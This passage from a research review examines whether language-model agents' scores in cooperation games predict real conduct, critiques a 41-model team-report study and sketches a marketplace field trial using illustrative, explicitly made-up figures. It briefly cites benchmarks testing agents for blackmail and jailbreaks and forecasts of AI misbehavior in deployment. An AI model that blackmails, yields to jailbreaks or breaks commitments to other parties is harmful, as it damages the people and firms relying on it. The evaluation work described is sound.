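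Prompting a model takes less work than training it, but the results are easier to misinterpret. If researchers tell an agent to "be cooperative" in both the game and the market, its behavior may change in both only because it follows instructions. A better test would use a prompt that changes behavior in the game without mentioning the market. The nearest existing example is in the 41-model study, where researchers prompted models to think about what other agents believe and want. The prompt moved their play in the games closer to what was best for the group, but it improved only one of three outcomes in the science tasks. Because the change in the games was small, this is weak evidence against a link between game play and performance in the science tasks.

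Even a clear result from models trained for the study may not apply to models that developers build in the ordinary way. Training on cooperation might change both game scores and trading behavior, while ordinary models' scores differ mostly because the models interpret the payoff rule differently. Game scores would then correlate strongly with trading behavior among the study's models but not among ordinary ones. The study could also miss a relation that exists among ordinary models if researchers train only on public goods games, which may raise the scores without changing the disposition that makes some models better partners.

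Manufactured versions also tend to be more extreme than commercial models, which inflates the correlation just as adding deliberately selfish agents to the sample does. The slope, or the change in cancellations for each ten-point change in the score, is easier to compare across studies. Researchers can check whether the slope is similar for manufactured versions and commercial models.

Researchers should also repeat the experiment with base models from different lineages. Twenty versions of Qwen2.5-7B can show how that model responds to training, but they count as only one case for a claim about language models in general. Training five versions each of four unrelated base models would take about the same amount of compute if the runs were similar in size, and would show whether the effect appears in more than one lineage.

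## What have studies of AI agents shown so far?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to link AI agents' scores in cooperation games to records of how the same agents behaved in deployment. The closest test is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, by Shivani Kumar, Adarsh Bharathwaj and David Jurgens. They had 41 models play six games, then had teams of the same models write scientific reports on a shared budget. The game scores predicted the quality of the reports, but cooperative play was often associated with worse reports.

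### The six games

All 41 models have public weights and between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. In the standard setup, ten copies of one model played in two groups of five, and each model played every game 50 times. A model's score in a game is its average choice on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Game | What the score measures | Best for everyone | Selfish or cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 10 | 0 |
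| Common pool | Units taken from a shared pool | 0 | 10 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, when players can pay to punish members of their own group | 0 | 10 |
| Collective risk | Units given per round to prevent a shared loss | 1 | 0 |
| O-Ring | Units withdrawn from a shared pool and put to work for the team | 6 | 0 |
| Public goods | Units given to the player's own group | 10 | 0 |

The common pool is a true dilemma. A unit is worth 1 to the player who takes it. If it stays in the pool, it triples in value and is split equally, so each of the ten players gets 0.3. Each player ends with 30 if nobody takes anything and 10 if everyone takes the maximum.

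The O-Ring game is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Players pay 1 for each unit they withdraw. A group's output depends on the product of its members' inputs, so one idle member reduces it to zero. Each player receives 20 if both groups produce enough. If everyone withdraws 6 units, output is just sufficient and each player ends with 14. If everyone withdraws 5, output falls short and each loses 5. If everyone withdraws 10, each ends with 10. A higher score is therefore better up to 6 and wasteful above it. When the others withdraw 6, a player who withdraws less gains nothing because the whole system fails. The game therefore tests coordination more than resistance to temptation.

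Some small models chose high numbers whatever the game. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B took 9.5 to 10 units from the common pool, which is selfish, but also put in 9.9 to 10 units of effort in the weakest-link game, which is cooperative. In the collective-risk game they gave 8.7 to 9.8 units per round, when 1 would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the games. Their scores are probably weak evidence of any inclination to cooperate.

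The instructions may also have confused the models. The public goods group has four members in the paper's formula, five in its description of the design and eight in the standard prompt. A model that was given the prompt as printed had the wrong payoff rule.

### Writing reports on a shared budget

In the second part of the study, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence. One team prepared the data, one built statistical models, one evaluated them, and one wrote the report. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. The four tasks were to analyze animal populations, find faults in sensor readings, identify medical biomarkers, and map mineral-like resources across an area.

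Agents could message other teams, ask them for more work, or ask them to start again. They paid for every token from a shared budget of between $0.50 and $10, and their prompt included an instruction to finish quickly when the budget ran low. The researchers also varied whether agents could see the budget. They sampled 3,473 combinations of model and condition and ran each about five times, for 17,388 runs in total.

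GPT-5.4-mini rated each report on three outcomes, which the analysis expresses on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Completeness* is how many of seven required sections have real content.
- *Quality* covers the use of numbers, standard methods, statistical tests and other teams' work.
- *Accuracy* is how well the findings match the known answers.

### The measurement-error model

A model's average over 50 games is only an estimate of its long-run behavior. Kumar and colleagues therefore used two linked equations:

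observed game score = underlying disposition + sampling error

report outcome = constant + game dispositions + task conditions + capability measures + error

The second equation has a separate coefficient for each disposition, condition and capability measure. The first equation moves imprecise scores toward the average of all models. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across models, about 1 ÷ (1 + SE²) of a model's deviation from that average remains, where SE is the standard error of its score. The largest standard error was 0.253, which leaves 94%. Sampling error was therefore a minor problem for these games, and the correction changes little by itself.

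The capability measures were scores on IFEval (following instructions), MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) and MATH-500 (mathematics), model size, and whether the model reasons at length before answering. The equation also adjusts for the task, the budget, whether the budget was visible, the team size, and whether the prompt encouraged agents to think about others' beliefs.

### What the scores predicted

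Each coefficient below is the expected difference in the outcome between two models whose game scores differ by one standard deviation, if all other variables in the equation are equal.

| Higher score in | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common-pool extraction | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common-pool extraction with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
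| Collective-risk contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods contribution | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

All the published 95% intervals exclude zero except the one for common-pool extraction and completeness (+0.043).

It is clear whether a high or low score is cooperative for weakest-link effort, the two kinds of extraction and public goods contributions. In the twelve comparisons between these four scores and the three outcomes, more cooperative play was associated with better reports in four and worse reports in seven, and one is unclear. Models that contributed more in the public goods game, the standard test of cooperation, wrote less accurate and less complete reports, although the judge rated their quality higher.

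O-Ring withdrawal is the most consistent predictor. A difference of 0.232 in completeness equals about one and a half of the seven sections. The withdrawn units are the investment in this game, and models that withdrew more did worse, yet Kumar and colleagues say in their summary that models that invest in team production write better reports. Their discussion of the results instead treats low withdrawal as saving resources for others. This interpretation makes sense if most models withdrew more than 6 units. If most withdrew less, the models with the worst reports did the most to make their teams succeed.

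The two common-pool coefficients for quality, +0.651 and −0.520, also need careful interpretation. They are very large for a scale from 0 to 1, but the two games are nearly the same, and a model one standard deviation above average in both has a predicted gain in quality of only 0.13. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as sensitivity to punishment, since a model that takes a lot without sanctions but little with them is responding to the rules. However, an unstable regression can also produce large, opposite coefficients when two predictors are strongly correlated.

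### Did the reports test cooperation?

The researchers intended the shared budget to make cooperation matter, because a team that overspends leaves less for the next team. But the budget was rarely tight. At the published prices, a run with the median token counts costs about $0.15, less than a third of the smallest budget. Only two of the 41 models averaged more than $0.50 per run. Neither the size of the budget nor hiding it from the agents had a clear effect on any outcome.

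The agents also had the same goal and, apparently, no private payoff. No agent could gain by breaking a promise or exploiting a teammate, so the task offered few chances to be uncooperative. Every agent ran on the same model, so a good report could come from four teams of competent agents that barely needed one another, and the researchers couldn't separate how a model treats others from how others treat it.

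The quality ratings in Kumar and colleagues' study also depend on competence. Quality is the outcome most open to a different explanation, because a model that writes more can include more numbers, tests and references. The researchers themselves suggest that models taking more from the common pool get higher quality ratings because they produce more output.

Accuracy is the hardest outcome to inflate, but also the hardest to judge. When a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated a subset covering 1,239 conditions, the two judges' ratings correlated 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness, but only 0.59 for accuracy. In a check on 50 reports, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. If the five points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, that is an error of 0.19, about eight times the O-Ring coefficient for accuracy.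 Random errors average out over thousands of reports, but a judge's bias toward one model's writing style would not.

One additional analysis compared game play with conduct toward teammates by counting cooperative and self-interested expressions in the teams' internal discussions. Models that played closer to the best outcome for everyone did not use significantly more cooperative or less self-interested language, after correction for the number of tests. With at most 41 models, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship, and word counts are a crude measure of how agents treat one another. The logs of messages, handovers and requests to redo work could provide better outcome measures than the reports do.

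### How firm are the coefficients?

The researchers included separate terms for each model and family when they analyzed game play, but not when they analyzed the reports. Because of this pseudoreplication, which the previous section explained, the true intervals for the reports could be about four times as wide as the published ones. At that width, the interval for weakest-link effort and accuracy would run from about −0.03 to 0.07, which includes zero. O-Ring withdrawal would still predict lower completeness, with an interval from about −0.33 to −0.14.

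An analysis without a term for each model also gives more weight to models with more conditions. The reasoning version of Granite 4.0 H-Tiny has 179 conditions, while Gemma 4 31B, one of the most capable models in the sample, has 6. The Granite 4 family accounts for about a quarter of all conditions.

Capability may explain some of what remains, because noise in the benchmark results used to control for it can make the game scores look more predictive than they are. The measurement-error model allows for noise in the game scores but treats the benchmark results as exact, and some of those look wrong. Qwen3.5-9B has a MATH-500 score of 51.2, below the 55.2 of Qwen3-0.6B, an older model with one-fifteenth as many parameters. On a graduate-level science test that the researchers did not include in the equation, Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.7 and Qwen3-0.6B scored 22.9.

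A third problem is that the researchers estimated the two equations together, so the reports influenced the estimates of the game dispositions. If a model's extraction score is slightly uncertain and its reports are excellent, the joint estimate shifts its disposition toward the value that best fits those reports, making the relation between dispositions and reports look stronger than it is. To check for this, the researchers estimated the dispositions from the games alone and then used them to predict the reports.

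| Result for quality | Estimated together | Games first |
|---|---|---|
| Common-pool extraction | +0.651 | +0.418 |
| Common-pool extraction with sanctions | −0.520 | −0.261 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.162 | −0.129 |
| Variation explained by the whole equation | 53% | 41% |

Every coefficient kept its sign across the three outcomes, which is reassuring. But the two largest coefficients fell by 36% and 50%, so Kumar and colleagues are too generous in calling the leakage "minimal". The negative relation between weakest-link effort and completeness shrank from −0.096 to −0.022, and its interval no longer excluded zero.

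They also tested a second wording of the games and found almost no change in how close the models came to the best outcome on average. This result helps in estimating the average level of cooperation, but it doesn't show that the models kept the same ranking, which matters more for prediction.

The study did not test its equation on models or model families left out of the fitting. The equation uses 11 measures that vary only between models, six from games and five of capability. With 41 models, 11 columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about 27% of the differences between models. A test on new families would show how much of the fit is real.

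The sample is also more varied than the models a buyer would choose between. It includes a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which a company is unlikely to use to run its purchasing department. The researchers left out the leading commercial models, partly so that neither judge would rate its own output.

Kumar and colleagues rightly call their result a predictive association and say it doesn't identify a cause, because an unmeasured capability could affect both the games and the reports. But they go further in their summary, where they call cooperative disposition a distinct property that general ability can't account for.

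The study recommends the games as an inexpensive way to screen models. One pass through all six games takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. But reliable scores require about 20 passes, which take about as long as three science runs. A buyer who wants to know how well a model writes reports in a team could use that time to test it on three reports instead. Game scores would be more valuable for predicting outcomes that are expensive or dangerous to observe directly, such as broken agreements, but the study doesn't include any such outcomes.

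### Predicting games from other games

Other researchers have tested predictions more directly, but only within games. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. With only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios, their method explained an average of 51%, and up to 70%, of the variation in held-out game choices.

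An average of 51% is impressive for so few scenarios, but its value for choosing between models depends on whether the variation comes from the models or the scenarios. If every model cooperates 90% of the time in one scenario and 10% in another, a forecast based only on the scenario will do very well. The method would help a buyer only if it is more accurate than such a forecast.

Za and colleagues also studied why models seem to cooperate more with copies of themselves. Models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own, so their cooperation depended on the expected match rather than the partner's identity. Scores from games among copies may therefore overestimate cooperation in a marketplace where an agent can infer little about its partner's choices from its own.

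Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, first fitted their forecasting method to games among 13 frontier models from six developers, then tested it on 91 other agents that students had built for a competition. Using a few earlier games by each agent, they forecast whether it would accept an offer and what it would offer next.

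One method has a small language model read the negotiation, then feeds the model's internal activity, rather than its answer, into a statistical predictor. With 16 earlier games per agent, adding this input raised the AUC for predicting whether an agent would accept an offer by about 4 points and reduced the error in forecasts of bargaining offers by 14%. The method also outperformed asking a large model to predict the next move.

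All 91 student agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, so they are a good test of whether forecasts carry over to new prompts and control software, but not to new models. Many of them were also closely related, because they were successive versions from 34 teams. The outcome was again a move in a bargaining or negotiation game.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers found a pattern of activity inside a model linked to generosity in the dictator game, then strengthened or reversed it. Strengthening it also made the model give more in public goods and trust games, and reversing it made the model give less. Ultimatum game choices shifted in a similar way. Behavior in different games can therefore share an internal cause, which a correlation between scores could not establish. It is unknown whether the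 same change would make an agent keep a delivery promise.

In Affonso's tests, models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. A prisoner's dilemma score may therefore be a poor predictor of how hard an agent will bargain over price.

A design problem in the same study affects comparisons between small and large models. Affonso had 16 mostly small models play one another as well as scripted strategies, while nine frontier models played only scripted strategies. Several frontier models cooperate mainly when their partner does, so Anthropic's larger models may have cooperated more than its small ones partly because they faced different partners.

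The goal stated in a prompt can change how much an agent cooperates. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had three models play prisoner's dilemma tournaments with and without rival teams. Two of the models cooperated most when they met both teammates and rivals repeatedly. But the agents' prompts also set a different goal in each tournament: to maximize a personal score, a group score, or both. The effect may therefore come from the goal as much as from the rivalry.

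### Questionnaires and records of work

Asking a model how it intends to behave would take fewer resources than having it play games. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models' answers with their behavior in tests of risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (agreeing with others under pressure). Some questions were about the exact task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. Others came from a general personality questionnaire.

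When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, stated intentions and related attitudes correlated about 0.40 with behavior on the three tests other than implicit bias. The personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing. In separate conversations, the relationship persisted for honesty and implicit bias but fell sharply for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that models asked about a policy tend to adopt it. A cooperation test could have the same effect if it were still in an agent's memory when the agent started work.

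The results also varied greatly between models. Across all four tests, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each figure compares runs of a single model under different settings, so these results don't show whether questionnaires can rank models.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured behavior from records of agents' work. The researchers collected 345,667 agent runs from 21 public benchmarks and analyzed a sample of 27,803 runs by 80 models. After adjusting for the task and the harness, they kept features of behavior that were stable within tasks, consistent across tasks and different between models. Only 79 of 318 features met these criteria, and the researchers grouped them into six traits, such as planning ahead and using energetic language.

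One requirement was that differences between models account for at least 10% of a feature's remaining variation. At 10%, a single run is a poor measure of a model, but an average over 100 comparable runs has a reliability of about 0.92. A trait that has little effect on one interaction can therefore be measurable in a large log. The models' personality questionnaires barely predicted these traits, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11.

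Zhao and colleagues excluded runs with several agents, so none of the six traits describes how an agent treats another agent. Their data also come from benchmark tasks, not companies' deployments. Researchers could apply the same method to negotiation logs if they had them.

### The evidence compared

Two studies in the table, the audit of agent-safety benchmarks and OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior in ChatGPT, come from earlier sections and did not measure cooperation. Only OpenAI's study checked predictions against behavior in deployment. It didn't use games, and its data came from one developer's models.

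| Study | Predictor | Criterion | Timing | Lineages | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Scores in six games | Reports by simulated teams | No advance forecasts; reports helped estimate the dispositions | 12 families | Three benchmarks, size, reasoning mode |
| Za and colleagues | 5 to 10 game scenarios | Choices in game scenarios | Behavior held back from fitting | Seven models | Different partners and instructions |
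| Shapira and colleagues | A few earlier games | Moves in bargaining and negotiation games | Held-out games by new agents | Six developers for fitting, one for testing | State of the game, past offers, dialogue |
| *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* | Capability rating | Tasks completed in a simulation | No advance forecasts | Four developers | None for the main correlation |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Questionnaires | Four behavioral tests | Same or separate conversations | 11 models from at least four developers | Matched settings |
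| Zhao and colleagues | Personality questionnaire | Traits in single-agent benchmark logs | No advance forecasts | 80 models | Task and harness |
| Audit of agent-safety benchmarks | Safety scores | Customer service, blackmail and jailbreak tests | No advance forecasts | Nine developers | Two capability tests |
| OpenAI's chat forecasts | Simulated replies | Misbehavior in real ChatGPT use | Some forecasts before release, some blinded | One developer | Previous rates and a standard test |

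## What would an adequate study look like?

To fill the gap in existing research, a study would have to score agents in games, register forecasts, and then record how the same agents treat others in a real market. The design in this section is an illustration, and every number without a named source is made up. The setting is at least plausible, since PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that a cryptocurrency exchange is opening a market where agents hire each other and settle payments by themselves.

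### The claim and the participants

The researchers want to test this claim:

> The share of orders a purchasing agent breaks in a buying game in March predicts the share it breaks on one marketplace from 1 April to 30 June, counting only orders it could gain by breaking.

The study tests 24 agent systems built on models from 10 lineages, with three systems from each of four lineages and two from each of the other six. All 24 have the same tools, memory settings and standing instructions, so any differences come from the models, but the results may not apply to other setups.

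*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used a similar design to test a sales agent on 100 consenting websites. The model was frozen a week before launch, and the rival model had the same interface, tools and prompt. The agent's vendor ran the study, and the agents sold to people rather than to other agents, so the study is a better guide to running a field trial than to how agents treat each other.

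In this imaginary study, 240 firms agree to take part, and the marketplace randomly assigns ten of them to each system, much as Anthropic randomly assigned models in Project Deal. The marketplace also picks the seller for each order at random from those offering similar terms.

Having ten firms per system matters because firms differ in how often they need to cancel. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one firm per system, the reliability of a system's breach rate could not exceed about 0.74, however many orders the firm placed. With ten firms, the limit is about 0.97.

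Before the study starts, the researchers give two random groups of firms the same agent and check that the groups' results match. A difference larger than expected by chance would suggest a fault in the assignment or the logs. Tannenbaum ran this kind of check, and two of the 100 sites failed it.

### A game that matches the market

The choice of game can greatly change an agent's score. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let models make their own announcements before choosing their actions. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% in the weakest-link game. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% across six games.

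A broken announcement can also help the other players. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the restaurant game, mostly by announcing an expensive dish and then ordering a cheap one, which lowered everyone's bill. GPT-5.2 kept ordering the expensive dish. A score for purchasing agents should therefore count only breaches that hurt the partner.

In the researchers' game, a buyer agrees to pay 60 points for a custom item worth 100 points to it, and the seller spends 20 points making the item. A rival then offers the buyer an equivalent item for 50.

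| Buyer's choice | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the order | 40 | 40 |
| Break it and buy from the rival | 50 | −20 |

The buyer gains 10 points by breaking the order, and the seller loses 60. The agent decides whether to order and writes its own confirmation, so the promise is its own. It can then only keep the order or break it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues found that when models overlooked harmless ways to earn more, it was mostly in games where they had to choose a number, so performance in such a game would depend more on calculation.

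The game's length should also match the market. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game and only 6% in the second. Since buyers on this marketplace rarely meet the same seller twice, each game has one order.

Each system plays 500 games, five for each combination of 25 wordings and four rival prices. In some extra games, the seller releases the buyer from the order. An agent that still refuses the better offer may not have understood the situation, so the researchers report results with and without such agents. They finish scoring by 15 March and save the prompts, the answers and the scoring code.

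### One primary outcome

The primary outcome is the number of broken commitments per opportunity. An opportunity occurs when the agent receives a cheaper offer after placing an order but before the seller delivers. The agent breaks its commitment if it cancels without the seller's consent, refuses delivery or doesn't pay.

The marketplace chooses one order in ten at random and shows the buyer a real cheaper offer, so that agents can't create their own opportunities to breach by searching for one. Only these orders count toward the primary outcome. The researchers separately report late payments, disputes, and breaches that follow the agent's own searches.

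Software can identify most breaches. When it is unclear whether the seller agreed to a cancellation, a model from an eleventh lineage reads the messages and decides. People check a random sample of its decisions without seeing the agents' names or scores.

### How many interactions does each system need?

The reliability of a system's breach rate depends on how much systems differ and how many opportunities each one has:

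reliability = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance within a system ÷ opportunities)

Suppose the average breach rate is 10% and systems' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance between systems is then 0.05² = 0.0025. Each opportunity ends in either a breach or a kept order, so the variance within a system is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per opportunity. Averaging over 50 opportunities reduces this to 0.09 ÷ 50 = 0.0018, which gives a reliability of 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.0018) = 0.58. With 1,000 opportunities, reliability is 0.97.

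The next table shows how this affects the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between game scores and conduct. It uses the earlier power formulas, with a reliability of 0.9 for the game score and within-lineage correlations of 0.5 for both scores and residuals. It leaves out differences between firms.

| Systems | Lineages | Opportunities per system | Reliability of breach rate | Chance of detection |
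|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 50 | 0.58 | 30% |
| 24 | 10 | 500 | 0.93 | 47% |
| 24 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 48% |
| 24 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 50% |
| 48 | 10 | 500 | 0.93 | 62% |
| 48 | 20 | 500 | 0.93 | 80% |

Increasing the opportunities per system from 1,000 to 10,000 adds almost nothing to the chance of detection. Dividing 24,000 opportunities among 48 systems from 20 lineages, instead of 24 systems from 10, raises it from 48% to 80%. The researchers therefore aim for 500 opportunities per system, which takes about 5,000 orders, or roughly 38 a week for each firm. They should spend any remaining money on more lineages.

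With 24 systems, the study is more likely than not to miss a correlation of 0.5. It is still worth running if nobody can find more lineages and everyone agrees beforehand that a nonsignificant result won't count as evidence against the games.

### The forecast and its rivals

Each of the 24 systems replaces an earlier version that worked on the marketplace from January to March under the same rules. The researchers have these earlier versions play the games too, and fit a forecasting formula to their scores and breach rates. When they forecast a system's conduct, they fit the formula without data from any version in that system's lineage.

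Suppose the formula is 4% plus 0.3 times the breach rate in the game. A system that breaks 20% of its orders in the game then has a forecast of 10% for the marketplace. The researchers compare such forecasts with three rivals:

- *The previous version's rate.* The researchers use it unchanged as the forecast.
- *Capability scores.* The researchers fit a second formula to the earlier versions, using their results on reasoning and tool-use benchmarks.
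- *Direct simulation.* The new system takes over real orders from the earlier version's log at the point where a cheaper offer arrived.

The previous rate is a strong baseline because it already reflects this marketplace, its sellers and its penalties. Williams and colleagues couldn't beat the previous rate overall, even with a detailed simulation of ChatGPT. But it doesn't reflect changes in the new version's disposition, so the games are most likely to improve predictions where two versions' game scores differ sharply.

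On 20 March, the researchers publish all 96 forecasts (four for each system), the code that produced them and the analysis plan. Under the plan, they score the forecasts with the loss function that OpenAI used.

### Simulating the marketplace

A simulation resembles the outcome much more closely than a game does. The agent sees real orders and has its usual tools, while another model plays the seller and software imitates the marketplace. Researchers can also simulate whole markets. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents, and Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

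Making a simulation realistic takes work. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator extra resources, such as the original transcript, the code and a database of past tool responses, and raised the rate at which its simulated coding transcripts passed for real from 11.6% to about half. A marketplace could provide similar records, but an outsider couldn't.

If the simulation forecasts breaches better than the games do, the games may still be useful as a cheap first test. Suppose a marketplace receives 200 new agent versions a year and wants to find the 20 that would break the most commitments. Simulating a version costs $2,000, while having it play the games costs $20.

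| Approach | Cost | Worst 20 versions found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate all 200 | $400,000 | 20 |
| Simulate 50 at random | $100,000 | 5 |
| Play the games with all 200, then simulate the 50 with the worst scores | $104,000 | about 12 |

These figures assume that game scores correlate 0.5 with conduct and that the simulation identifies every bad version it tests. The games more than double the number of bad versions found for almost the same money, but eight still go undetected. That could be acceptable for choosing which agents to monitor, but unacceptable if one bad agent could bankrupt a supplier.

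The saving from using games depends on their needing much less time and far fewer tokens than the full task. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* reports that games were a median of 67 times faster than the full task and used 38 times fewer tokens. But a reliable score requires many games, so a buyer should compare the total time and tokens needed for a usable score with those needed for a usable simulation.

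### Consent and limits on harm

Both buyers and sellers have to consent, because the sellers bear most of the cost of broken orders. In Project Deal, Anthropic waited until participants had completed a survey to tell them that some had a weaker model. That delay is hard to justify when firms' money is at stake. The researchers should tell firms from the start that they will receive a randomly chosen agent, and hide only which one.

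Showing buyers cheaper offers causes some breaches that wouldn't otherwise happen. With 12,000 opportunities and a breach rate of 10%, sellers would face about 1,200 broken orders. If each costs a seller $20 on average, the researchers would need about $24,000 to compensate them. They shouldn't mention the compensation to the agents, since an agent told that sellers will be repaid may treat cancelling as harmless.

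The study excludes medical supplies and other goods that someone could urgently need, and limits each order to $300. An independent monitor follows the outcomes, which the researchers can't see until July. The monitor withdraws any system that has broken more than 30% of its commitments after at least 50 opportunities. The analysis includes that system's record up to the day it leaves, so that the worst agents aren't left out.

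### When a model changes midway

The firms agree to keep each system unchanged until 30 June, but a developer may retire a model or release an urgent security fix. Firms shouldn't delay a security fix for the study.

When a system changes, the researchers count its outcomes only up to that day. Stopping halfway lowers reliability surprisingly little, because 250 opportunities still give a reliability of about 0.87. The new version plays the games before it takes any orders, and the researchers register a new forecast for it. They analyze it separately from the original 24 systems because it adds another close relative rather than a new lineage.

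Developers may be more likely to replace agents that behave badly. The researchers therefore record the reason for every change and register a second analysis that uses only each system's first 30 days. They also rerun a small fixed set of games every week, in sessions separate from the agents' work, to detect unannounced updates.

### Analysis and publication

The primary test is whether systems that broke more orders in the games also broke more commitments on the marketplace. The researchers run this test with the wild cluster bootstrap described earlier, which allows 1,024 patterns of sign flips with ten lineages. They then compare the errors of the four sets of forecasts.

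With only 24 systems, small differences between forecasts mean little. If forecasts based on the games were more accurate than those based on the previous rate for 15 systems, chance could easily explain it. They would have to be more accurate for at least 18 to reach the usual 5% threshold, and that calculation assumes the systems are unrelated.

The table gives possible results and the conclusion each would support. The intervals count the 24 systems as about 17 independent ones.

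| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.70 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.88), and the games clearly beat all three rivals | The games help forecast breaches by similar systems on this marketplace |
| Same correlation, but the forecast rates are twice the actual ones | The games can rank systems, but the rates need recalibration |
| Same correlation, but the games add nothing to capability scores | A buyer who already has capability scores has little reason to pay for the games |
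| Same correlation, but simulation is clearly more accurate | The games may be useful for screening if they are much cheaper |
| Clear relation between lineages, but a precise estimate near zero within them | The games may help choose a developer, but not a version |
| Clear negative correlation | Nobody should use low breach rates in the game as a sign of good conduct here |
| Precise null: correlation near 0 (interval −0.2 to 0.2) | Any linear relation on this marketplace is weak, so the games are a poor way to rank systems |
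| Inconclusive: correlation of 0.25 (interval −0.25 to 0.65) | The games could be useless or very useful, and the study can't tell |
| All systems have nearly the same breach rate | There was too little variation to test the games |

A study of this size can't show that a correlation is close to zero. Even if the observed correlation were zero, the interval would run from about −0.47 to 0.47. Narrowing it to ±0.2 would take about 130 systems, with lineages of similar size. Researchers would probably have to repeat the study over several generations of models and pool the results, treating new versions from old lineages as related to the earlier ones.

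The researchers' contract with the marketplace requires publication whatever the result. The marketplace may remove customers' names and trade secrets, but it can't block or delay the main findings. The researchers release one row of data for each system, with its model version, game score, four forecasts, number of opportunities and number of breaches. Outsiders can then recompute the main results, but not the labels.

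### A version without company access

Researchers without a partner company can test whether the games predict behavior in a realistic simulated market. They could build one with *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment in which agents represent consumers and businesses. The market would have to let buyers break accepted orders and sometimes benefit from doing so.

*Diagon* (2026), a programmable market where agents trade work, includes an experiment with agents prompted to be honest, adversarial or collaborative. Researchers could use similar prompts to check the buying game first. If the game can't distinguish agents prompted to be honest from those prompted to be adversarial, it is unlikely to detect the subtler differences between ordinary models, and the researchers should replace it before going further.

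Researchers can then add real owners and goods at modest cost. Suppose 60 volunteers each receive $50 and tell an agent what they would like to buy and sell. The researchers run the market 41 times, assigning the 24 systems differently each time, and the volunteers exchange goods according to one randomly chosen run. If each run produces 160 deals and half the buyers receive a tempting rival offer, each system receives about 137 such offers, which gives a reliability of about 0.79. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the same people and goods appear in every run.

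The agents will sometimes misjudge what their owners want. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, agents' rankings of books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. These errors would make the volunteers' satisfaction a noisy outcome. Whether an agent kept its order depends much less on how well it judged its owner's preferences.

This version needs no private logs, and the researchers can include every publicly available lineage, perhaps more than any one marketplace uses. They can also register forecasts and, if the volunteers agree, release every conversation.

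A study in a simulated market can't show that the games predict conduct in deployment. The agents may recognize the market as an experiment, and they have no lasting business relationships, company policies or large sums at stake. A strong correlation between game results and behavior in the simulated market would justify asking a real marketplace for access. A precise estimate near zero would be a reason to improve the games before asking, though they might still predict behavior that the simulated market failed to reproduce.
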